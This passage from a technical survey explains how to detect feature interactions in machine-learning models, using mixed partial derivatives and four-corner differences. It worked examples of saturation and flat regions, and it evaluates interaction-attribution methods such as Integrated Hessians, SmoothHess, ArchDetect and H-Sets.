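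*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smooth example with one feature, 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, yet the slope at x = 1 is 0.034. Replacing x with x₁ + x₂ gives a smooth function similar to min(1, x₁ + x₂). The new function's mixed partial derivative at (1, 1) is about −0.001, while its four-corner difference on the unit square is −0.987.

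A flat region alone is not evidence of an interaction. The function min(1, x₁) + min(1, x₂) is additive, yet it is flat wherever both features exceed 1. Its creases are parallel to the axes, while the crease of min(1, x₁ + x₂) is diagonal.

### An interaction in one corner

Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The product

σ(20(x₁ − 0.8)) · σ(20(x₂ − 0.8))

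is close to 1 when both features are well above 0.8 and close to 0 when either is well below. Its mixed partial derivative is the product of the two factors' slopes. At (0.2, 0.2) each slope is about 0.00012, so the derivative is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. At (0.8, 0.8) each slope is 5 and the derivative is 25. The four-corner difference on the unit square is about 0.982², or 0.96.

The function is real-analytic, so its interaction is pervasive in the exact sense, but 96% of that four-corner difference comes from the 16% of the domain where both features exceed 0.6. Near (0.2, 0.2), the interaction would be hard to detect even with a modest rectangle. On a square of side 0.1 centred there, the four-corner difference is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which single-precision rounding would hide if the output also included the term x₁ + x₂.

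A smooth function can also be exactly additive on most of its domain. Take φ(t) = e^(−1/t) for positive t and 0 otherwise, as before, and consider

x₁ + x₂ + φ(x₁)φ(x₂)

on the square where both features run from −1 to 1. On the three quadrants where at least one feature is negative, the last term vanishes and the function is x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1) the mixed partial derivative is e⁻², about 0.135, and the four-corner difference of the whole square is also e⁻².

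The interaction sets in very gradually. At (0.1, 0.1), inside the interacting quadrant, the mixed partial derivative is only 0.00002. Testing a random rectangle is more likely to reveal the interaction than testing a random point, because the rectangle need not lie entirely inside that quadrant. Its four-corner difference is non-zero whenever its top right corner has two positive coordinates. If two random points are opposite corners of the rectangle, the probability of this is 9/16, whereas a single random point lands in the quadrant with probability 1/4.

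### Flat regions in fitted models

Fitted models can also have flat regions. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to house prices in Boston. For each observation, they drew a curve showing how the predicted price changed with the age of the homes, with the other features held at their observed values. Below an age of about 60, the slope was close to zero for every observation. Above 60, the curves tended to rise in areas whose homes had more rooms than the median and to fall elsewhere. Someone who examined only areas with newer homes would have found no interaction between age and any other feature.

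*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured saturation in image classifiers. The researchers interpolated linearly from a blank baseline to each of 2,500 photographs and recorded the classifier's score for the correct label. In Inception-v3, the score had on average covered 90% of its total change after 28% of the path. The figures for two other networks were 38% and 49%.

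But these networks were flat only along the path. In the saturated stretch, the slopes for individual pixels stayed well above zero but largely cancelled when added up along the path. An unchanging output therefore does not show that the mixed partial derivatives are small.

In some networks, the slopes fall to zero. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) uses hand-built networks that read symbols one at a time and have a parameter that sets how saturated their units are. At the highest saturation described, multiplying each input by its slope gives every symbol a score of zero.

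Attention in language models can saturate as well. When softmax makes one attention weight close to 1, a small change in the scores hardly moves it. Activation patching replaces the output of one internal component with its value from another input and measures the change in the model's output. *AtP* (2024) studies a shortcut that estimates this change from a slope. The shortcut missed many components that mattered, especially queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention scores. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network greatly reduced the misses.

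Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for flat regions directly. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They took its values after the first layer for two prompts, fed the model 50 mixtures of the two sets of values, and measured how far the final layer's output moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" replacing "very", the output hardly changed near either prompt and jumped in between. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

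Untrained models showed no such jumps, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. If two internal features both help determine which side of a jump the model is on, they interact across it, even though tests on either side may find no interaction. The experiment moved along one line at a time, so it did not test pairs of features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested changes in two directions at once. They found flat regions in six language models, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had reported Gemma as an exception. One pair of directions represented wealth and gender. According to the curve they fitted, changing both together pushed the response past a chosen threshold when each change was about 75% of the size needed in that direction alone.

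This does not establish an interaction, because two additive responses, each below the threshold, could also exceed it together. The cause of the flat regions is also uncertain. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour error correction, in which the network suppresses noise from unrelated features, but acknowledge that the regions may reflect a more general robustness acquired in training.

The choice of test inputs may also matter. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that barriers separate the activations produced by real text, while synthetic activations mostly share a single basin. Tests on synthetic activations may therefore cross fewer barriers than tests on real ones.

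### Cancellation on a large rectangle

For x₁ · |x₂| the derivative gives the right answer and the large rectangle the wrong one. The mixed partial derivative is 1 when x₂ is positive and −1 when x₂ is negative, so the features interact on every open region. Yet on the square from −1 to 1 the four-corner difference is

1 − (−1) − 1 + (−1) = 0

The upper half of the square has a four-corner difference of 2 and the lower half has −2, so they cancel, as the two halves did for x₁²x₂.

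This square is a natural choice because people often centre a feature at zero and compare a low setting of −1 with a high setting of 1. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang et al.) tests its detector on artificial functions with every feature set to 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. With those settings, the detector would give x₁ · |x₂| an interaction score of zero.

Varying the corners solves the problem. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) takes the absolute value of the four-corner difference for many pairs of inputs and averages the results. For x₁ · |x₂|, the average is 2/9 when both inputs are drawn uniformly from the square.

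### Switches and steps

A switch lets one feature turn the effect of another on or off. Let f equal x₁ when x₂ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. f is additive within each half of the domain because it depends at most on x₁ there. The mixed partial derivative is zero wherever it exists, but the four-corner difference on the square from −1 to 1 is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated data from a similar function,

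0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ ≥ 0]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The slope in x₂ is 5 when x₃ is at least 0 and −5 otherwise. With corners at −1 and 1, the four-corner difference in x₂ and x₃ is 20, but the mixed partial derivative is zero on both sides of the switch. Comparing slopes in x₂ between the two sides reveals the interaction at once. Averaging them hides it. In a model fitted to 1,000 simulated observations, the average effect of x₂ looked flat, while the curves for individual observations clearly rose or fell.

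A decision tree is a more extreme case because its derivatives are all zero wherever they exist. If a tree predicts 1 when both features exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, its four-corner difference on the unit square is still 1.

The features in this tree interact only at the point (0.5, 0.5), and a rectangle has a non-zero four-corner difference only if it surrounds that point. Near (0.5, 0.9), the prediction depends only on whether x₁ exceeds 0.5, so the function is additive there even though it has a jump. A randomly placed square of side 0.01 surrounds (0.5, 0.5) about once in 10,000 attempts, whereas it crosses the crease of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) about once in 50.

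Features can also interact in a tree when they do not interact in the function it approximates. Suppose a tree with three leaves approximates x₁ + x₂ on the unit square. It splits on x₁ at 0.5, then splits only the right half on x₂ at 0.5. The average values in the leaves are 0.75 on the left, 1 at the lower right and 1.5 at the upper right. The four-corner difference is 1.5 − 0.75 − 1 + 0.75 = 0.5. Splitting the left half on x₂ at 0.5 as well would give it leaf values of 0.5 and 1 and reduce the difference to zero.

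Correlated features make such artefacts more likely, because a tree can split on a second feature in place of the first. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* discourages this by favouring splits on features already used in the same branch.

A score that averages mixed partial derivatives is zero for every switch and step in this group, and for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and min(1, x₁ + x₂), whatever inputs it averages over. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) defines its interaction score as the average absolute mixed partial derivative. The method is for differentiable models, and it misses the interactions in these functions because they are not differentiable everywhere.

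### The scale of the output

Many classifiers compute a score called the logit and pass it through the sigmoid to get a probability. If the logit is x₁ + x₂, the features do not interact in it. They do interact in the probability, σ(x₁ + x₂), whose mixed partial derivative at (1, 1) is about −0.08. When both features run from 0 to 2, the four-corner difference is

0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28

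The reason is again that the output has an upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when one feature has brought it close to 1, the other can add little.

*BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) gives a more extreme case. The logit is 5 + 3A₁ + 3A₂, where each feature is −1 or 1. The probability is 0.27 when both features are −1, 0.993 when exactly one is 1, and 0.99998 when both are. The coefficient of A₁A₂ in the probability is about −0.18, a quarter of the four-corner difference of −0.72. On the probability scale, the model therefore behaves much like min(1, x₁ + x₂).

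Features can also be additive in probability but interact in the logits. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 at the four corners, with 0.1 and 0.7 at opposite corners, are additive because 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0. The same four-corner difference computed on their logits is −0.5.

Using probabilities as the output can also create flat regions that the logit does not have. Miglani and colleagues point out that softmax multiplies the slope of the correct label's logit by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that label. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When a model is confident about an input, its probability is therefore nearly flat around that input, even if the logit is not.

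In real data, changing the scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in people exposed to asbestos, tobacco, both or neither. Compared with people exposed to neither, the risk was 10.2 times as high with asbestos alone, 21.7 times with smoking alone and 43.1 times with both. On the scale of risk, the four-corner difference is 43.1 − 21.7 − 10.2 + 1 = 12.2, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the logarithmic scale, it is about −1.6, which was statistically distinguishable from zero. The data are therefore compatible with independent effects that add, but not with independent effects that multiply.

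Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this with 1,000 simulated observations of the outcome e^(x₁ + x₂ + noise). The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is significant in a regression of the outcome itself but not in a regression of its logarithm.

No increasing transformation can remove an interaction in which the effect of one feature changes direction. In the invented bicycle example, the model predicts more rentals at 8:00 than at noon on a working day and fewer on a day off. Any increasing transformation preserves these orderings, but an additive function must rank the two hours the same way on both days.

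A perfectly flat region can also create an interaction that no strictly increasing transformation of the output can remove. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), moving x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect when x₂ = 1 and raises the output when x₂ = 0. After any such transformation, the effect would still be zero in the first case and positive in the second. The sigmoid is different because it never becomes completely flat, so the logit can undo it.

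### How easily sampling misses an interaction

Suppose two features interact only inside a square of side 0.05 somewhere in the unit square. The small square covers 0.25% of the domain. A random point misses it with probability 0.9975, so n independent points all miss it with probability 0.9975ⁿ, which is 78% for 100 points and 8% for 1,000.

If an interaction occupied at least 0.3% of the domain, at least one of 1,000 random points would fall inside it at least 95% of the time. Finding no interaction at any of these points therefore makes a region that large unlikely, if the test is sensitive enough to detect the interaction at each point. This result is not evidence against an interaction that occurs only on a crease.

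Four-corner differences are little better at detecting an interaction confined to a small patch in the interior. If the function is additive apart from a term that is zero outside the patch, a rectangle can detect the interaction only when at least one of its corners falls inside. A rectangle defined by two random points has about a 0.95% chance of this. That is nearly four times the chance for a single point, but each rectangle needs four evaluations of the function. With 1,000 evaluations, or 250 rectangles, the chance of missing the patch is about 9%.

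The odds worsen quickly as an interaction requires more features to lie in narrow ranges at once. The figures below are for the case where each feature must fall within a particular interval of length 0.05.

| Features that must coincide | Share of the domain | Chance that 1,000 points all miss | Points needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 8% | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 88% | 24,000 |
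| 4 | 0.000625% | 99.4% | 480,000 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 9.6 million |

Wide ranges do not help much when there are many features. One of Tsang and colleagues' artificial functions has 40 features, each equal to −1 or 1, and contains a term that is 1 when the first 20 features all equal 1 and −1 otherwise. The first two features interact only when the other 18 all equal 1. A random setting of those 18 has a 1 in 262,144 chance of meeting this condition, so 1,000 random settings would all miss the interaction 99.6% of the time.

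The function contains a second such term, for features 11 to 30. Four established detectors ranked its interacting pairs little better than chance, with scores between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tsang and colleagues' own detector scored 1 because it keeps the other features at their values in the input being examined, where they all equal 1. A random search would almost never find such an input.

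### The functions compared

Each range in the table applies to both features. The last column describes the whole domain.

| Function | Point | Mixed partial derivative | Rectangle | Four-corner difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | Interaction, only across the crease |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 | Interaction, only across the crease |
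| σ(20(x₁ − 0.8)) · σ(20(x₂ − 0.8)) | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 1 | 0.96 | Pervasive interaction, negligible over most of the square |
| x₁ + x₂ + φ(x₁)φ(x₂) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 to 1 | 0.14 | Interaction in one quadrant, exactly additive on the other three |
| x₁ · \|x₂\| | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | Pervasive interaction |
| x₁ if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 to 1 | 2 | Interaction, only across the line x₂ = 0 |
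| 1 if both features exceed 0.5, otherwise 0 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | Interaction, only around (0.5, 0.5) |
| σ(x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | −0.08 | 0 to 2 | −0.28 | Pervasive interaction |
| Logit of σ(x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | Additive |

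## Tests of methods that measure interaction around one input

Several methods measure how strongly two features interact in a model's prediction for one input. They differ mainly in how far from that input they evaluate the model. If the input lies in a flat region, a method that evaluates the model only nearby can miss an interaction farther away. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is a convenient test because its whole interaction lies on the crease x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the point (0.2, 0.2) lies in the flat region below it.

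### The raw Hessian

The simplest method computes the mixed partial derivative at the input. The software that computes gradients during training can also compute second derivatives, so the method needs no sampling or settings.

In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero at almost every input. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that averaging it over many noisy copies of the input does not help. Using the softmax probability as the output gives non-zero values, but where the logits are linear, all of that curvature comes from the softmax.

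Many recent networks avoid the problem because their activations are smooth. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU as the norm in modern designs. The Hessian of such a network can still be too small to measure in a flat region. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that the Hessian at one point may not predict the interaction between two large changes.

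### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

One way to get a non-zero Hessian from a ReLU network is to replace every ReLU, after training, with the smooth function SoftPlus:

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βt))

SoftPlus gets closer to ReLU as β increases. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) replaced ReLU with SoftPlus because this needs no retraining, and *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* still used the same replacement in 2025.

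The result depends heavily on β. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.2, 0.2), the mixed partial derivative after the replacement is 0.36 when β is 2, 0.025 when β is 10, and about 9 × 10⁻²⁵ when β is 100.

The replacement can also create an interaction. The function

ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

is zero everywhere, because the two terms cancel. Their SoftPlus versions do not cancel, and at (0, 0) the mixed partial derivative becomes β/2, which is 5 when β is 10. A trained network could contain units that cancel in the same way, so a non-zero result after the replacement proves an interaction only in the substitute network.

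### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's method, Integrated Hessians, adds up curvature along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The baseline is a reference input, often one meant to carry no information, such as a black image. The method builds on Integrated Gradients, which credits each feature with part of the change in output between the two. Write a for the input, b for the baseline and f₁ for the slope of f in x₁. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 the credit

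φ₁(a) = (a₁ − b₁) ∫₀¹ f₁(b + u(a − b)) du

This credit is itself a function of the input, so one can apply the same formula to it and ask how much of it is due to feature 2. The answer is the interaction score:

Γ₁₂ = (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ uv · f₁₂(b + uv(a − b)) du dv

where f₁₂ is the mixed partial derivative. Substituting t = uv turns the double integral into a single one:

Γ₁₂ = (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) ∫₀¹ t · log(1/t) · f₁₂(b + t(a − b)) dt

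The weight t · log(1/t) is zero at both ends of the line from the baseline to the input, and largest about 37% of the way along it. Curvature right at the input therefore has almost no effect, so saturation there does not hide an interaction closer to the baseline.

Janizek and colleagues compare the raw Hessian with Integrated Hessians on a network that computes "exclusive or", meaning its output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The network is saturated at all four combinations of on and off, so the raw Hessian is zero at each. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a score of −5.48 when both features are off in the baseline and on in the input.

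They also prove that the method satisfies several axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores for all ordered pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to f(a) − f(b).
- **Self-completeness:** a feature whose scores with all other features are zero keeps its whole Integrated Gradients credit as its own.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in only two features, the scores for those two account for the whole change in output.
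- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Linearity:** the scores of a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sums of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** Γ₁₂ equals Γ₂₁, and two features that the function treats identically get equal scores if their values are equal in both the input and the baseline.

Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus breaks implementation invariance. The cancelling function above and a network that always outputs zero compute the same function before the replacement, but different functions after it.

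Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not the share assigned to the interaction. With the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), the interaction causes all of the change in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), because neither feature changes the output alone. As β grows, Γ₁₂ approaches 0.17. The pair, counted in both orders, receives 35% of the change, and the features' own scores receive 65%. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) call this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. In their example, x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero, Integrated Hessians assigns five ninths of the product term to the features individually.

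Their alternative first computes a feature's credit with every other feature at its baseline value and treats the result as the feature's own effect. It then divides the rest of the feature's credit among the other features according to how much that credit changes as each one moves to its input value. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), this method assigns the whole change in output to the interaction.

The baseline can also determine whether Integrated Hessians detects an interaction. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.2, 0.2), the score is 0 with the baseline at (0, 0), because the line from the baseline to the input never reaches the crease. With the baseline at (1, 1), the line crosses the crease and the score is about 0.12. (These are again the limits as β grows.) Integrated Hessians can miss an interaction even when the input and baseline are far apart. ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) has a four-corner difference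 of −0.5 on the unit square, but it is flat along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its score between those two points is 0.

To test the method on known interactions, Janizek and colleagues simulated data with ten independent features, each normally distributed with mean zero. The target was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise terms, and a network's predictions correlated with it at above 0.99. They removed interactions in the order each method ranked them, retrained the network and recorded how fast its error rose. They repeated this for five kinds of term: tanh(x₁ + x₂), cos(x₁ + x₂), x₁x₂, max(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, x₂).

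On all five, Integrated Hessians found the strongest interactions sooner than the raw Hessian and three other heuristic methods, and it did as well as two methods based on Shapley values. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over every order in which features could switch from baseline to input. Methods based on Shapley values become very slow with many features. The researchers estimated that one would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even with a sampling shortcut. Integrated Hessians needed fewer than 300 points along the line, and often about 50, to approximately satisfy completeness.

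These results support the method for interactions near the middle of the data. None of the five functions has an interaction that occurs only in a remote corner, which a line from a central baseline might never reach.

The method also gave plausible results for text. A language model correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative adjectives interacted positively with one another because of saturation, as in the earlier example of "dreadful" and "unwatchable".

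### SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues' method blurs the function before measuring its curvature. The blurred function's value at a point is the average of f over points drawn from a normal distribution centered there. Blurring spreads each crease over a band, so the Hessian of the blurred function is non-zero near the crease as well as on it. Unlike the SoftPlus replacement, blurring acts on the output of the whole network. Blurring cannot create an interaction in an additive function, because a blurred sum is the sum of the blurred terms.

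A result called Stein's lemma makes the computation possible without any second derivatives. In its simplest form, it relates the average slope of a function under random noise to the average product of the noise and the function's value. Torop and colleagues apply the same idea to slopes and prove that it gives the Hessian of the blurred function even when f is a ReLU network. If the noise δ has standard deviation σ in every feature, then

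mixed partial derivative of the blurred function = average of δ₁ · f₂(x + δ) / σ²

where f₂ is the slope in x₂. In practice, one draws many values of δ, computes the network's slopes at each noisy input, multiplies and averages. If moving x₁ upwards tends to raise the slope in x₂, the average is positive.

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the result has an exact formula. The blurred function's slope in x₁ is the probability that the noisy sum exceeds 1. The rate at which this probability changes with x₂ is the probability density of the noise at the distance between the sum and 1. At (0.2, 0.2) that distance is 0.6, and the noise in the sum has variance 2σ², so the mixed partial derivative is

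e^(−0.09/σ²) / (2σ√π)

With noise of 0.1 in each feature, this value is about 0.0003. With noise of 0.3, it is about 0.35, roughly a thousand times larger. The function and the input are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the radius. Increasing the noise beyond about 0.42 lowers the value again, because the average then includes more of the flat and sloping regions on either side of the crease.

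Reducing the noise does not make the measured interaction converge to a true strength either. As the noise shrinks, the blurred function approaches f, but its mixed partial derivative goes to zero off the crease and grows without limit on it. At (0.5, 0.5), which is on the crease, the derivative is 2.8 with noise of 0.1 and 28 with noise of 0.01.

Sampling makes small values even harder to detect. With noise of 0.1, only about one in 90,000 noisy copies of (0.2, 0.2) crosses the crease, so an estimate from 1,000 copies would be exactly zero 99% of the time. In a function that also has ordinary slopes, random error would hide such small values. For x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, estimates from 10,000 copies with noise of 0.1 have a standard deviation of about 0.07.

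When there are many features, a little noise in each one moves the input a long way. The typical distance is σ times the square root of the number of features. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, a σ of 0.1 gives a distance of about 5.5. To describe the model within a distance ε of the input, Torop and colleagues therefore set σ to about ε divided by the square root of the number of features.

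One test compared SmoothHess with the SoftPlus Hessian at the centre of a square where a network had learned the function Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of the four values, at all but the smallest noise levels. The SoftPlus Hessian varied widely with β and was rarely close to 2.5. SmoothHess therefore weights all directions evenly, as intended, but 2.5 is not the interaction in any quadrant and has the wrong sign for the quadrant where K is −10.

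The researchers also checked how well slopes and curvature together predict the output of image classifiers near an input. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons, even though they tried over 100 values of β for SoftPlus and only three noise levels for SmoothHess. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the mean squared error for a class logit within a distance of 1 from the input was 0.12 with SmoothHess, 0.25 with SoftPlus and 0.49 with blurred slopes alone. These results show that the curvature as a whole is useful, but they don't show that the score for any particular pair of pixels is right.

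### ArchDetect

Tsang and colleagues' detector, ArchDetect, takes the four-corner difference between the input and a baseline. It uses no derivatives, so it works on ReLU networks and decision trees without smoothing. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), it detects the interactions in both ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and min(1, x₁ + x₂), although the second function is saturated at the input. At (0.2, 0.2), the result depends on the baseline, as it does for Integrated Hessians. The four-corner difference of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 with a baseline of (0, 0) and 0.6 with a baseline of (1, 1).

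With more than two features, one must also choose a context, meaning the values of the other features. If each can take either its input value or its baseline value, 40 features give about 275 billion contexts for every pair. ArchDetect uses only two, one with all the other features at their input values and one with all at their baseline values. In each context, it divides the four-corner difference by the area of the rectangle and squares the result, then averages the two squares. For text and images, Tsang and colleagues set the area to 1. Squaring prevents interactions of opposite sign in the two contexts from cancelling, but positive and negative interactions inside one rectangle can still cancel.

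The benchmark has four artificial functions. One is the function with 40 features described earlier, on which ArchDetect scored 1 and four other methods did little better than guessing. The results were similar for two more functions, in which some interactions appear only when certain features all have particular values. On the fourth function, which is built from products, every method scored at least 0.94. Integrated Hessians could be tested only on this function, because the other three have jumps.

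A perfect score was to be expected because Tsang and colleagues designed the test functions so that every interaction appears in one of the two contexts ArchDetect examines. The benchmark therefore does not test whether two contexts are enough in a trained model.

The method assumes that no interaction among more than three features appears only when some of them have their input values and others their baseline values. Suppose every feature is 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline, and a model contains a term that equals 1 when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₄, x₅ and x₆ are −1, and equals −1 otherwise. The interaction between any two of these features shows up only when the other four have a mixture of input and baseline values. Neither context used by the method has such a mixture, so all 15 pairs get a score of zero.

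Tsang and colleagues argue that such terms are unlikely when the baseline is meaningless, like the underscore they substitute for a deleted word. The argument is weaker for tabular data, where every possible baseline is an ordinary value. In the bicycle model, for instance, noon on a day off is as meaningful as 8:00 on a working day.

They also checked whether adding random contexts changed which pairs ranked highest in a language model and an image classifier. The ranking changed a lot between the first context and the second, then quickly stabilized. This suggests that further contexts rarely change the average much, but an interaction that appears in only one context out of thousands would also barely change it.

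### Many baselines instead of one

Some methods use many baselines instead of choosing one. Janizek and colleagues proposed a version of Integrated Hessians that draws its baselines from the training data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) does the same with four-corner differences. For each of many training rows, the method computes the four-corner difference between one feature and all the others taken together, using the row as the baseline. The average over rows shows how much the feature's effect depends on the rest. Because positive and negative differences can cancel, Oh also reports the average of their absolute values. Oh then looks for the individual features that interact with this one, testing one pair at a time with the remaining features fixed at their input values.

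When Oh applied the method directly to artificial functions with known interactions, it found every interaction and no false ones. On models fitted to data from such functions, 86% to 91% of its top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 91% to 95% for methods designed specifically to score interactions. Some of the errors may come from the models. Oh notes that tree ensembles can show spurious differences for individual rows even when the features act additively in the data. As in the three-leaf tree above, these differences are interactions in the fitted model but not in the process that generated the data.

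You also cannot tell from a score alone what kind of interaction is present. If the training rows cover the four combinations of two on/off features equally, the average four-corner difference is −1/4 both for "or" at an input where both features are on and for "and" at an input where only the first is on. The features are substitutes in the "or" example, while in the "and" example the missing feature blocks the effect of the other. Oh distinguishes the two by also measuring what the remaining features achieve without the feature in question. This identified the right mechanism in about three quarters of test cases, compared with none for interaction scores alone.

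In a model of medical insurance costs, the interaction part of smoking's effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. An explanation of one person's prediction would therefore give the wrong sign of this part for people on the other side of 30.

### H-Sets

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) finds groups of interacting pixels in an image and then scores each group. It returns to the raw Hessian but uses it only to find the groups, because second derivatives vanish where the model is saturated, so scores based on them would make some interactions look too weak.

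The search starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients credit within a segment of the image, such as an object or part of one. It adds pixels whose mixed partial derivative with the starting pixel exceeds 0.5, then repeats this from each added pixel, up to 2,000 or 3,000 pixels per group. The researchers replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation to get a usable Hessian. They chose one other than SoftPlus, which gave noisy interactions. The method scores a group by adding up slopes along a line from a baseline to the image, changing only the pixels in randomly chosen subsets of the group.

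Separating grouping from scoring only partly solves the saturation problem. If two pixels interact but the model is saturated at the image, their mixed partial derivative is close to zero, so they never enter a group or receive a score. The published rule also accepts only positive derivatives, so it would ignore substitutes, such as the features in min(1, x₁ + x₂), whose interaction is negative.

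Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on four image classifiers and two data sets, ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. They removed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's output fell. On a scale where higher is better, H-Sets scored between 0.26 and 0.38 on ImageNet and between 0.60 and 0.65 on the birds. In the main comparison, it beat the other five methods, including Tsang and colleagues' method, on every classifier. It took between 16 and 46 seconds per image, while Integrated Gradients took less than a third of a second.

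The test measures whether the chosen pixels matter, not whether they interact. DeepLIFT, which credits features individually, scored higher than H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet classifiers (0.43 against 0.34 on one of them). Raising the threshold for the mixed partial derivative from 0.1 to 0.8 had no consistent effect on the score. Starting from random pixels instead of those chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the score on every classifier, so Integrated Gradients accounts for part of H-Sets' success.

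Mehrotra and colleagues also trained a classifier on digits accompanied by a small patch that revealed the label, and H-Sets correctly highlighted the patch. This too is a test of importance. None of these experiments compares the groups with interactions known in advance.

### What a positive or negative result establishes

A local interaction is also a global one, so a single non-zero result can show that a global interaction exists, provided the result is exact and concerns the original function. Without further assumptions about the function, a zero result cannot show whether a global interaction exists. The table assumes exact calculation. A sampled estimate counts as non-zero only if it is larger than the sampling error.

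| Method | Where it evaluates the model | A non-zero result establishes | A zero result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Hessian | At the input | Interaction at the input | Interaction anywhere else |
| Integrated Hessians | On the line from the baseline to the input | Interaction somewhere on the line, though for ReLU networks only in the smoothed version | Interaction off the line, or cancellation along it |
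| SmoothHess | At random points around the input | Interaction somewhere in the domain, not necessarily at the input | Cancellation between different directions |
| ArchDetect | At four corners in each of two contexts | Interaction between the input values and the baseline values | Interaction in other contexts or between other values, or cancellation inside the rectangle |
| H-Sets | At the input, starting from selected pixels | Positive interaction at the input, though for ReLU networks only in the smoothed version | Negative or saturated interactions, and pairs that the search never reaches |

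A method that uses a baseline measures whether two features interact between their baseline values and their input values. If the input and the baseline have the same value for either feature, the result is always zero. For the bicycle prediction at 8:00 on a working day, a baseline of noon on a day off gives a four-corner difference of 520. A baseline of noon on a working day gives 0, whatever the model has learned, because only the hour differs. For the same reason, a black pixel has no measured interaction with anything when the baseline is a black image. Averaging over baselines drawn from the training data avoids depending on a single one, but most hours in the bicycle data fall on working days, so most rows would contribute zero and the average would understate the interaction.

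The choice of radius also changes what the score measures. With a small radius, the score covers only inputs that barely differ from the one being explained, and in a flat region the correct answer may be that no features interact. A larger radius includes inputs for which the model behaves differently, so the score becomes an average that may not describe the model's behaviour at any of them. Anyone who reports an interaction score for one input therefore needs to report the baseline or radius too. Computing the score at several settings would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

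## Tests of methods that average interaction over many inputs

Averaging over a data set gives each pair of features one score for the whole model, so nobody has to choose a single input or baseline. The score then depends on how often different inputs occur, so a strong interaction at rare inputs may barely change it.

### The average squared derivative

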